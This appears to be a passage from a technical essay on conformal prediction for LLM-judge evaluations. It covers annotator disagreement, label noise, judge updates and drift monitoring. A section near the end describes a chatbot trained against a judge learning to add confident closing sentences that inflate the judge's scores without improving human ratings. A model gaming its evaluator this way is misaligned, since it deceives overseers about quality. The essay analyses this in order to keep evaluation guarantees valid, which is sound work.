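| 20 | 94.5% |
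| 50 | 91.8% |
| 100 | 90.9% |

With nine tasks, the threshold is the largest error on any item in any of them. For ratings from 1 to 5, the prediction sets will then often cover the whole scale. Leaving out the infinite score would narrow them, but in a simulation by Lee and colleagues with ten calibration groups and an 80% target, this reduced coverage to 76.6%.

Shihab and Afrin's seven benchmarks are too few for this method. Setting one aside as the new task leaves six, which support a guarantee of at most 6/7, or 85.7%. The 17 MMLU subjects would be enough, since 16 calibration subjects give a threshold that covers 95.6% of the errors.

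Tasks may not be exchangeable at all, because a company doesn't draw its next task at random. Its product team chooses the task, often because it is unlike anything the chatbot did before. Even if tasks are exchangeable, the 90% guarantee is an average over possible new tasks. The judge could do well on nine tasks out of ten and miss every human rating on the tenth, and the tenth could be the only task a company adds.

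A few labels from the new task help considerably. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, combine them with data from other groups, using some of the labels to adjust the predictions to the new group and the rest for calibration. They tested this on the incomes of recent immigrants in California, with 20 areas as reference groups and a 90% coverage target. Without labels from the new area, the method of Lee and colleagues gave intervals averaging about $531,000 wide. The new method reduced the average width to $316,000 with five labels and $175,000 with 20, and coverage stayed above 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction with only the 20 local labels gave $211,000, so data from the other areas helped. The guarantee requires that a group's size be unrelated to the distribution of its data, which could fail if the company collects more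 ratings for tasks on which its judge performs poorly.

If the company doesn't want to assume that tasks are exchangeable, it can calibrate on the new task alone. Nine randomly chosen contract summaries with human ratings are enough for a finite threshold at 90% coverage, whereas calibrating across tasks would require nine whole tasks.

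## Calibration and test labels from different annotators

Suppose three people rate each of the nine contract summaries, and the company calibrates on the average of their ratings. The 90% guarantee then applies to the average of three such ratings of the next summary, not to the rating of the one lawyer who will read it.

The rank proof requires the new item's label to come from the same process as the calibration labels, including who the raters are, what instructions they get and how the company combines their ratings. A change in any of these is a conditional shift. Reweighting the answers can't correct it because the distribution of answers hasn't changed, so every density ratio is 1 and the weighted threshold equals the ordinary one.

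*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) shows that labelling procedures differ widely among well-known data sets. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, uses the majority label of five annotators. COCO, a collection of photographs, marks an object as present if any one of eight annotators saw it. Some editions of the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge left out every item on which annotators disagreed. Calibrating on data filtered this way gives no guarantee for contested items, because the calibration set contains none.

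The choice of raters matters even when each answer gets only one rating. If the company picks a rater at random from a large pool for every answer, including the new one, the ratings are exchangeable. But if three people rated the 299 answers between them and a fourth rates the new one, the company has data from only three raters. It could treat raters as it treated tasks, but it would then need at least nine raters to get a finite threshold at 90% coverage.

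### Averages and single ratings

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100 and the judge always gives the rating that a very large group of people would give on average. Single ratings are normally distributed around this average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The company calibrates on the mean of three independent raters, which has a standard deviation of 10/√3, or 5.8 points. With a large calibration set, the 90% interval is the judge's rating plus or minus 1.645 × 5.8 = 9.5 points. That is 0.95 standard deviations of a single rating, so the interval contains one rater's score only about 66% of the time.

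The table gives coverage of a single rating for different numbers of raters, with the half-width of the interval in brackets. The last column also includes the judge's own errors, which have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Ratings averaged per calibration label | Perfect judge | Judge with its own errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% (16.4) | 90% (23.3) |
| 3 | 66% (9.5) | 82% (19.0) |
| 5 | 54% (7.4) | 80% (18.0) |
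| 10 | 40% (5.2) | 78% (17.3) |

The loss of coverage is greater for the better judge, because a poor judge already needs wide intervals, which also allow for disagreement among raters. The choice of calibration label therefore matters more as judges improve.

If the company instead calibrates on single ratings and wants to cover the mean of three, the perfect judge's interval of ±16.4 points is wider than it needs to be and contains that mean 99.6% of the time. Sheng and colleagues' intervals for summaries are for averages of three ratings, so they probably contain a single person's rating less often than the reported coverage suggests.

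### Voted labels and the experts behind them

Stutz and colleagues measured such a loss on medical images of 1,949 cases of skin disease, with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists ranked the conditions they thought plausible for each case. Stutz and colleagues count a first place as 1, a second place as 1/2 and a third place as 1/3, then rescale the totals to add up to 100%. If one dermatologist ranks eczema first and psoriasis second, and another lists only psoriasis, eczema gets 40% and psoriasis 60%.

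The voted label is the condition with the highest share, here psoriasis. A prediction set containing only psoriasis includes the voted label but covers just 60% of the experts' opinion. Stutz and colleagues calibrated on voted labels with a coverage target of 73% (72% in the abstract). The sets reached that target for voted labels but covered only 62% of the experts' opinion on average. In one of the cases they show, the set left out melanoma, a dangerous cancer, although experts had listed it.

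### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, calibrates on the range of expert opinion:

1. For each of the n calibration items, draw m labels at random, each with a probability equal to its share of the annotators' opinion.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of every drawn label, which gives m × n scores.
3. Set the threshold to the score with rank m(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

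With 299 answers, three draws per answer and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 810th smallest of 897 scores. On the skin images, the method with ten draws per case reached the 73% target on average, and the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.

With one draw per item, this is ordinary split conformal prediction, and coverage of a randomly drawn expert label is at least 1 − α. With more draws, every calibration item appears several times and the new item only once, so the scores are no longer exchangeable. Stutz and colleagues prove only that coverage is at least 1 − 2α in this case, or 80% at α = 0.10. Each round of draws gives a valid p-value, but the average of these dependent p-values is guaranteed to be valid only after it is doubled. A second version of the method sets aside part of the calibration data to correct the averages, which raises the guarantee to (1 − α)(1 − δ) for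 IID data, where δ is a small number the user chooses. In their experiments, coverage was close to 1 − α even without this correction.

The simple version has the full guarantee. Suppose the new item also has m drawn labels, one of which is the label to be predicted. Of all m(n + 1) scores, at least a share 1 − α are no larger than the one with rank m(n + 1)(1 − α). The items are exchangeable, and so are the labels drawn for any one item, so the score of the label to be predicted is among these with probability at least 1 − α. The company doesn't know the new item's scores, but leaving them out can only raise the threshold. Lee and colleagues' method for new tasks rests on the same argument and gives the same threshold if each item counts as a group of labels.

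Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, obtain 1 − α coverage in another way. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1, and the average of several e-values is also an e-value, whether or not they are independent. In their example, the e-value is the new item's score divided by the average of all n + 1 scores, and the rule keeps a label if this e-value is below 1/α. The resulting prediction sets are wider. On the company's original 299 gaps at α = 0.10, the rank rule kept ratings within 1 point of the judge's, while this rule would keep ratings up to 5.7 points away, which covers the entire scale from 1 to 5.

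Having many experts rate each item is therefore useful but not necessary. Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* that the difficulty of collecting label distributions severely limits the method in their field. But a company that wants to cover one person's rating can pay a single, randomly chosen rater per answer and keep the 90% guarantee. Extra ratings of the same answer only make the threshold depend less on which rater was chosen, and the money is usually better spent on rating more answers.

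### How far people disagree about text

The ten-point shortfall comes from medical images. For a chatbot's answers, the gap depends on how much people disagree about them, and recent data suggest they often do. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. A model judge did modestly better when more people agreed. On a graded scale, its agreement with the winning label was 0.34 where two of the five people had chosen that label and 0.38 where three or four had, although the paper describes the judge's performance as heavily correlated with human agreement.

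Majority labels, which *Trust or Escalate* uses, also affect guarantees for accepted verdicts. Suppose a judge matches the majority on 90% of accepted pairs, and on average 90% of people side with the majority on those pairs. The judge's rate of agreement with a randomly chosen person is then between 80%, if all its errors fall on unanimous pairs, and 90%, if they all fall on evenly split ones.

Majority labels can also distort the judge's confidence. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) study corrections that make a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. In a constructed example, annotators split 70 to 30 on one of three groups of items. A standard correction fitted to majority labels reduced the average error of the probabilities from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but raised it from 6.26%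 to 9.64% when measured against individual annotators' labels. Fitting the correction to individual labels avoided this on four benchmarks, including one of language data, and a single label per item worked as well as the full distribution of labels.

Labels drawn from a judge's prediction of how people's opinions divide would be cheaper than human labels, but the predictions tested in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) were too inaccurate to support a claim about human raters. The test used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted how the labels for each pair would split. Its predictions differed from the real distribution about three times as much as two random halves of the annotators differed from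 each other, although its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

### When label noise makes sets too wide or too narrow

If the company regards single ratings as imperfect measurements of a correct rating, it needs to know whether calibrating on them is safe. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, start from the fact that the guarantee always holds for the noisy label itself. They prove that it also holds for the correct label if noise tends to raise the scores, which means that for every value t

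P(score of the noisy label ≤ t) ≤ P(score of the correct label ≤ t)

The threshold is then at least as high as it would be with correct labels. In one test, an image classifier was calibrated on one annotator's labels and checked against the majority vote of about 50 annotators. The annotator differed from the majority on about 5% of the images, and coverage rose from 90% to about 93%. Intervals calibrated on the average of ten people's ratings of photographs likewise covered the average of about 200 people's ratings more often than intended.

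Stutz and colleagues found too little coverage because they calibrated on votes and tested on individual opinions. Einbinder and colleagues did the opposite, calibrating on labels from one or a few people and testing on labels from a larger group, so they found too much.

But some kinds of noise lower the scores. Einbinder and colleagues simulated several, which would correspond to the following mistakes by the company's raters:

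| Error in the calibration labels | Example | Coverage of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | A rater sometimes clicks the wrong number | Above target |
| Symmetric scatter | A rater is sometimes too strict, sometimes too lenient | Above target |
| Labels pulled toward the average | Raters avoid 1s and 5s | Below target |
| Rare labels replaced by the most common one | Raters overlook the few harmful answers | Below target |

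In practice, raters are also likely to see the judge's rating before they give their own. Many will then move toward it, which shrinks the gaps between their ratings and the judge's. If everyone moves halfway and the gaps would otherwise follow a normal distribution centered on zero, a 90% interval calibrated on these ratings would contain only 59% of the ratings that people would have given independently. The company can prevent this by hiding the judge's rating from raters.

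If the company knows that at most 5% of its labels are wrong, it can protect itself by calibrating at α = 0.05 instead of 0.10. A set that contains the noisy label misses the correct one only if the two differ, so the total miss rate is at most 5% + 5%. (The first version of the work, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022), prints this correction with the wrong sign, which would make the sets smaller.)

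A less wasteful correction is possible when the company knows more about the noise. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to find the noise-free threshold from noisy labels alone. The idea is simplest when a share ε of labels are replaced by a label picked uniformly at random:

coverage of noisy labels = (1 − ε) × coverage of correct labels + ε × average share of all labels in the set

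Suppose ε is 10% and the average set contains half of the five ratings. For 90% coverage of correct ratings, the threshold needs to cover only 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the noisy ones. The method assumes that errors depend only on the correct label, not on the text, but raters probably make more mistakes on difficult answers. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) gives coverage bounds that hold for any noise, but its practical corrections also need assumptions about how the errors arise. *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) instead treats corrupted or missing labels as a distribution shift and corrects for it with extra information about the labelled items. For the company, that information might be how long each rater spent on an answer.

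### Calibration labels from a stronger model

Suppose a stronger model, instead of people, rates the 299 answers. If the answers are exchangeable, each prediction set has at least a 90% probability of containing the rating that the stronger model would give. This is useful if the stronger model is too expensive to run on every answer, but the guarantee doesn't apply to human ratings. If the stronger model's rating differs from the human one on 20% of answers, coverage of human ratings could be as low as 70%.

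Whether it is that low depends on errors that the two models share. Suppose that, on the scale from 0 to 100, the judge and the stronger model each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points around the human rating. The gaps between the two models then have a standard deviation of 5.7, and the 90% interval is 9.3 points either way. It contains the human rating 98% of the time, because the stronger model's errors only widen the interval.

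If both models also share an error with a standard deviation of 8 points, perhaps because both overrate confident prose, coverage of the human rating falls to 70%. The shared error cancels when the company subtracts one rating from the other, so the gaps and the intervals stay the same. The company therefore can't detect the error from model ratings, however many it collects. Fifty human ratings would usually be enough, since the company would expect about 15 misses with the shared error and about one without it.

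Shared errors of this kind are plausible. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels of four language models with those of individual annotators on four content-moderation data sets. The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they chose a label that no annotator had chosen. All four models also diverged consistently from the same demographic groups of annotators. The models have only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to current judges, but they are a reason to check whose ratings a labelling model reproduces.

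A company with few human ratings can also use unlabelled answers. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) keeps the human ratings as the reference and adds unlabelled answers to the small labelled calibration set, so that coverage varies less from one calibration set to another.

### One truth or several opinions

What a prediction set should contain depends on why raters disagree. If they disagree about whether a chatbot stated the refund deadline correctly, some of them have made a mistake, because that question has one right answer. Whether its apology sounded sincere may have no right answer, so they may disagree about it without anyone being mistaken.

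For the refund deadline, the set should contain the correct label. More raters or a better-informed one help the company find it, and calibrating on single ratings is acceptable if the raters' mistakes are scattered. The skin conditions are partly similar, because each patient has a particular disease. But identifying it would often take invasive tests, and Stutz and colleagues note that further opinions often don't settle the diagnosis. Their guarantee therefore covers what experts would say, which may not match the patient's disease.

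For the apology, averaging removes differences that the company may want to know about. One reasonable aim is a set that contains a randomly chosen person's rating 90% of the time. Requiring the set to contain everybody's rating would usually be too strict. In one of the data sets that Lai and colleagues used, an average of 32 people rated each message for offensiveness on a five-point scale. They were unanimous on 0.5% of messages and used an average of 92% of the available ratings per message, so a set containing every person's rating would exclude almost nothing.

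Coverage for a random person is still an average across people. If 8% of users find a certain kind of joke offensive and everyone else likes it, the prediction sets could miss all of those users' ratings and still have 92% coverage. Separate thresholds for groups of raters would prevent this, if the company knows which group each rater belongs to.

Conformal prediction can also predict how annotators' opinions divide. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) constructs a region of label distributions that contains the annotators' distribution for a new item with probability at least 1 − α. For each possible distribution, the method averages the model's label scores, weighted by the share of annotators who choose each label, and keeps the distribution if the average reaches a threshold. Suppose a judge gives answer A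 a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If a share λ of annotators prefer A, the condition is 0.8λ + 0.2(1 − λ) ≥ 0.5, so the region contains every split in which at least half prefer A. The guarantee assumes that the same annotators label the calibration and test items, so a new group of annotators would invalidate it too.

The company may not know in advance whether its raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they hold different opinions. Lail divides the variance of a new rating into three parts: each rater's inconsistency, the differences between raters, and the judge's uncertainty about the average rating. More ratings reduce only the third. The company can't separate the first two with one rating per person per answer, but it can ask the same people to rate some of the answers again a few weeks later. If they mostly repeat their own ratings and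 still differ from each other, they probably hold different opinions.

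## Changes in the evaluated model, the judge or the item writer

The company can keep its task and its raters and still lose the guarantee by replacing a model. The rank proof needs exchangeable items and one score function for all of them. Four common changes conflict with these requirements:

| Change | What fails in the proof |
|---|---|
| A new chatbot | The new answers have a different distribution from the calibration answers |
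| A new judge | The new item's score comes from a different function than the calibration scores |
| A chatbot trained to get high ratings from the judge | The distribution of answers keeps moving, and it moves toward the judge's errors |
| A model that writes the test questions | Questions with a common origin are dependent, and a new writer brings a new distribution |

### A new evaluated model

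Suppose the company replaces its chatbot but keeps its users, judge and raters. The questions stay the same, but each item also includes the chatbot's answer, and the judge may make different errors on the new chatbot's answers. If the judge overrates long answers and the new chatbot writes longer ones, a 4 from the judge now corresponds to a lower human rating than it used to.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) measured such changes in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, using five systems that answered the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B. Two others used the same model, one with a different random seed and one with a different system prompt. The fourth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth gave deliberately poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, from 0 to 1, so the results concern agreement with a stronger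 model, not people.

On the base system's answers, Landesberg and Narayan fitted a function f that converts the judge's score S into an expected reference score. For each of the other systems they then tested whether the conversion was still right on average:

E[Y − f(S)] = 0

Here Y is the reference score. Three systems passed, but the unhelpful system failed with an average of −0.31, so the converted scores overrated its answers by nearly a third of the scale on average.

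Landesberg and Narayan say that this error does not change the ranking of the systems, because the unhelpful system's corrected score of about 0.48 is well below the others' scores of about 0.75. But if subtracting 0.31 gave 0.48, the uncorrected score was 0.79, which would have ranked the unhelpful system first. Their high ranking accuracy suggests that 0.48 is the uncorrected score and that the true score is about 0.17.

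They recommend 50 to 200 labels per system for this test. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test at the 5% level with 100 labels has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.056, so smaller errors will often go undetected. Passing the test is also weak evidence that prediction sets contain the human ratings. A judge that scores half the answers two points too high and the rest two points too low passes because its errors average zero, but an interval of one point either side of its scores would miss every human rating. To check prediction sets, the company should count how many of the same labels fall outside them.

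The check matters most when the same model is both chatbot and judge. On programming tasks with automatic tests, GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 0.065 on average, even after conversion.

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to estimate the new systems' scores by reweighting the base system's answers. Each answer's weight was the probability that the new system would write it, divided by the probability that the base system would. For the three systems that differed from the base in more than the seed, the effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the data, or about 20 to 35 answers. For the copy with a different seed, every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but it was 26%, so the computed probabilities were unreliable.

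Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95% for those three systems. The estimates then put pairs of systems in the right order only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this mainly to poor overlap, since the base system rarely writes the kind of answer typical of the others. Another, simpler reason is that an effective sample size of 95% means the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate for the new system is close to the base system's own average.

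### Weighting a few judgement features

Full-text density ratios fail for a more general reason, which *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes as information overload. A text contains many details that reveal which model wrote it but are unrelated to the judge's errors.

Suppose the old chatbot opened 1% of its answers with a greeting, the new one does so 90% of the time, and greetings affect neither the judge nor the raters. The density ratio is 90 for answers with a greeting and about 0.1 for the others. Three of the company's 299 calibration answers have a greeting, and together they carry 90% of the calibration weight, so the effective sample size is below 4. For a new answer with a greeting, the point at infinity has 23% of the weight, more than the 10% the interval may miss, so the 90% interval covers the whole scale.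 If the company had left greetings out of the density ratio, every weight would have been 1 and the old threshold would still have been valid.

Noh and colleagues therefore reduce each item to a small set of features Z, chosen to explain the judge's errors, and estimate the density ratio for Z alone. They presented the method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI), at an ICML 2026 workshop. Their experiments changed the evaluated model, the way it responds, and the topic. Across these shifts, RoWCI's coverage was closer to the target and more stable than that of the conformal and non-conformal methods they compared it with.

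Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, use RoWCI to train a language model and spell out the formulas. A judge, Qwen3-4B, sees eight responses to one question and gives each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on five features:

- whether the answer survives an independent check
- whether the reasoning supports it
- whether it meets the stated requirements
- how many of the other responses agree with it
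- whether it is more common than any rival answer

A function s(Z) predicts the true label Y from these features, and the nonconformity score is |s(Z) − Y|. The rest is weighted conformal prediction, except that the classifier used to estimate the density ratio takes only the features as input. The interval for a new response is s(Z) plus or minus the weighted threshold, clipped to [0, 1].

The guarantee now requires covariate shift in the features alone, so they have to capture everything relevant that has changed:

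P_old(Y | Z) = P_new(Y | Z)

Overlap is much easier to achieve than with full texts, because five features with three levels each can distinguish at most 243 kinds of response. Shihab and Afrin also weighted a few groups instead of whole texts, but they grouped items by wording, which may be only weakly related to the judge's errors.

Using fewer features makes the weights more stable but the assumption less plausible. Suppose the new chatbot invents sources and people rate it lower for this, but the judge never checks sources. The features then look the same as before, so all the weights are close to 1 and RoWCI doesn't correct for the lower ratings.

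### A new or silently updated judge

When the company replaces its judge, the scores are no longer exchangeable, even if the answers still are, because the threshold comes from the old judge's errors and the new item's score comes from the new judge's error. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the old judge's errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, so the 90% interval extended 16.4 points either way. If the new judge is just as precise but 10 points harsher, that interval contains the human rating only 74% of the time.

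This is the easiest of the four changes to repair, because the stored human ratings don't depend on the judge. The company can run the new judge on the 299 old answers and recompute the gaps and the threshold. In the example, the interval widens to about 22.9 points either way, or returns to 16.4 if the company first uses separate data to correct the harshness. The full guarantee holds again, provided the new answers still resemble the old ones and the new judge was not trained on the stored ratings. If the judge had memorized those ratings, its gaps would be too small.

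Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show why the company should re-score every stored answer rather than only adjust for the average difference. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. A pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring 30% would have kept a noticeably different set after each upgrade. Some of this difference is noise, because running the same version twice also changes the set. The last column gives the part that the upgrade added.

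| Upgrade | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Share of the top 30% that changed | Added by the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (interval includes zero) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The new Gemma scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did and the best third 0.43 higher, so the changes nearly cancel in the average. For Qwen and Gemma, a linear conversion from old scores to new ones accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

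The upgraded Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variety in its scores. The same upgrade did not cause this problem on code reviews.

Zhang and Yang recommend converting scores if only the average has moved, re-scoring everything if the order has changed, and withholding the judge if its scores have collapsed. Conformal calibration would give valid prediction sets in all three cases, but with a collapsed judge the sets would be about as wide as with no judge at all. The company should therefore check the new width before it switches.

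The company also cannot assume that newer judges are stricter. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the larger set of proposals, but the more capable of two DeepSeek models was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the other on a smaller set.

A provider may also update a judge without telling anyone. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes keeping a fixed set of answers with human labels and having the current judge re-score one of them at regular intervals. Because the answers and labels don't change, a lasting change in the gaps between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. A separate monitor tracks the scores of new answers. If both checks raise an alarm at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge makes the other alarm unreliable.

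Li tested this by switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of answers. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When Li made the scoring prompt stricter instead, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs. The fixed answers cannot reveal an update that changes the judge's ratings only for some new kind of answer, because their own ratings stay the same.

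*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a different problem, in which the judge stays the same but its agreement with people falls because users, company policies or the cases have changed. Because the score function hasn't changed, re-scoring old answers doesn't help, and the company needs new human labels. *PromptOps* uses recalibration to improve the judge's prompt, which recovered performance with two judge models. But a new prompt changes the score function, so the judge then needs a new threshold, calibrated on separate labels.

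### Training and selecting answers to please the judge

Suppose the chatbot writes several answers to each question and the company sends the one the judge rates highest. That answer is likely to be good, but the judge is also likely to have overrated it.

We can calculate the size of this effect in a simple case. Each judge rating is the human rating of the answer plus an independent error, and the human ratings and the errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The company calibrated on unselected answers and uses an interval of 16.4 points around the judge's rating.

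| Answers to choose from | Average gain in human rating | Average overrating by the judge | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 85% |
| 16 | 12 | 12 | 69% |
| 64 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

Selection improves the answers, but only half of the improvement in the judge's scores is real, and coverage falls as selection becomes stricter.

The company can avoid this loss. The choice depends only on the judge's rating, so this is a covariate shift: human ratings of answers with a given judge rating have the same distribution as before. If the company predicts the human rating by moving the judge's rating halfway toward the average, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 7.1 points whatever the judge's rating. An interval extending 11.6 points on either side of that prediction has 90% coverage, however many answers the company chooses from. Without this correction, the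 miss rate is still at most nα when choosing one of n answers, because the choice can make any kind of answer at most n times as common. With four answers and α = 0.01, the limit is 4%.

Training against the judge is more dangerous because it changes what the chatbot writes. Suppose the chatbot learns to add a confident closing sentence that raises the judge's rating by five points but leaves the human rating unchanged. A judge rating of 80 then typically corresponds to a lower human rating than it did in the calibration set. This conditional shift can grow for as long as training continues, and the company has no simple limit like nα.

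*Range-GRPO* estimates new density ratios at every training step that uses unlabelled questions, to account for changes in the model. It keeps the calibration labels fixed and uses fresh responses from the current model to estimate how the mix of features has changed. This corrects for a change in the mix but not for a change in how the features relate to the labels. Two of the five features measure agreement among the eight responses, and training may make a model's responses more alike. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would get the maximum score for agreement. The intervals also affect training, so the calibration labels influence the distribution of later responses, which the proof for weighted conformal prediction doesn't allow.

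Lee, Noh and colleagues report coverage only for a toy task, in which GPT-2 learns to pick one of ten words by a hidden rule. Coverage averaged 93% over the whole training run, against a target of 90%, but it could have declined toward the end. The intervals spanned about 36% of the scale. The features were fixed properties of the words, such as their frequency, so there was no judge to exploit.

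In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on labelled mathematics problems and unlabelled exam questions from other subjects correctly answered 56.6% of questions on benchmarks outside mathematics. The best competing method that used the same kind of data scored 52.9%. The intervals were evidently useful for training, but the result doesn't show how often they contained the correct label.

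Milder pressure may do little harm. Zhang and Yang had proposals revised over six rounds with feedback from a judge and detected no advantage in that judge's scores over a generic control. With 20 proposals in the comparison, they could rule out only fairly large effects, and six rounds of revision exert far less pressure than thousands of training steps.

### Test items that a model writes or filters

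A model that writes test questions often produces many from the same starting point. Suppose it writes 96 questions and the chatbot answers each one eight times, for a total of 768 calibration answers. (*Range-GRPO* calibrates on 768 responses to 96 questions, though its questions come from an existing collection.) Answers to the same question tend to have similar scores, so an answer to a new question is not exchangeable with the 768.

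In the extreme case, all eight answers to a question have the same score. The ordinary rule then sets the threshold at the 87th smallest of 96 distinct scores, and average coverage is 87/97, or 89.7%. The average barely falls, but coverage varies more between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points instead of 1 point for 768 independent answers. Landesberg and Narayan allow for the same dependence in their error bars by resampling whole prompts instead of single answers.

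The problem is worse when the model starts from fewer ideas. If it develops six ideas into 50 scenarios each, and scenarios from the same idea get the same score, coverage for a scenario from a seventh idea is 6/7, or about 86%. Methods based on hierarchical exchangeability would treat each idea as one unit and return the whole scoring scale as the prediction set, because six units are too few for a 90% guarantee.

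Filtering can reduce coverage more than dependence does. Suppose a second model discards unclear scenarios before people rate them, but the company later relies on unfiltered scenarios. If 30% of those are unclear, and the threshold covers 90% of the clear ones but only 60% of the unclear ones, coverage falls to 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 81%. The company can avoid this by applying the same filter to both sets, but the guarantee then applies only to scenarios that pass the filter.

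A new item writer changes the distribution of questions, which also changes the chatbot's answers and the judge's errors. Reweighting can't help if the new writer produces situations that the old one never did.

Some item writers adapt to earlier results, for instance by making the next scenario harder whenever the chatbot behaves well. The items are then no longer exchangeable, because the newest is likely to be among the hardest. The company can restore exchangeability by drawing the calibration and test items at random from one large pool written without feedback, though that pool may be quite unlike what real users ask.

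### Correcting an average for the judge's errors

Companies often want a chatbot's average score rather than a prediction for each answer. A judge's consistent errors are especially harmful to that average because more data doesn't reduce them. With 4,961 answers scored from 0 to 1, sampling error produces a 95% confidence interval that extends at most 0.014 on either side of the average. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, the average of the judge's raw scores was typically off by 0.083, and the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value in none of the 50 runs.

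Their correction uses reference labels for a small random part L of the answers. It averages the converted scores of all n answers and adds the average error on the labelled ones:

estimate = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/|L|) Σ (Yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(Sᵢ))

The second sum runs over the labelled answers, and f₋ᵢ is a version of f fitted without answer i or others in its group, which keeps the errors from looking too small. The method repeats the calculation on resampled data to find the width of the interval. Excluding the unhelpful system, coverage was about 95%, compared with 15–52% for intervals that treated f as exact. With labels for 5% of the answers, the method put 99% of system pairs in the right order at about one fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Across all sample sizes and label shares, it ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

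If the labelled answers are a random sample of the new chatbot's answers, the second sum corrects the average even when f is wrong. If they come from the old chatbot, the correction works only if f has the same average error on both chatbots' answers.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from a different assumption. Their judge gives yes/no verdicts on whether an answer is correct. Its sensitivity q₁ is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity q₀ is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of all answers, the estimated share of correct ones is

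(p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If 60% of the answers are correct, the judge accepts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of them all, and the formula gives (0.66 − 0.30)/0.60 = 60%. The company has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human labels, and the confidence interval also accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

According to the ICML 2026 abstract of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the method "remains unbiased under distribution shift". This is true if the share of correct answers changes while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but a new chatbot can easily change them. Suppose it makes more convincing mistakes, so that the judge now rejects only half of the incorrect answers. If 60% of answers are correct, the judge accepts 74%, and the formula with the old specificity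 returns 73%, which removes almost none of the error.

The evidence for robustness comes from a simulation that holds both rates fixed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena win rates for six models, where their 95% intervals had coverage between 95% and 99%. But they split each model's data at random into calibration and test parts, so there was no shift between the two.

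Landesberg and Narayan assume instead that answers with a given judge score have the same average quality as before. The two assumptions generally conflict when the share of correct answers changes. Suppose half the answers used to calibrate the judge from the example were correct. Then 75% of the answers it accepted and 12.5% of those it rejected were correct. If a new chatbot gets 80% of its answers right and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge accepts 78% of them. The formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives the correct share of 80%, while applying the old 75% and 12.5% gives 61%.

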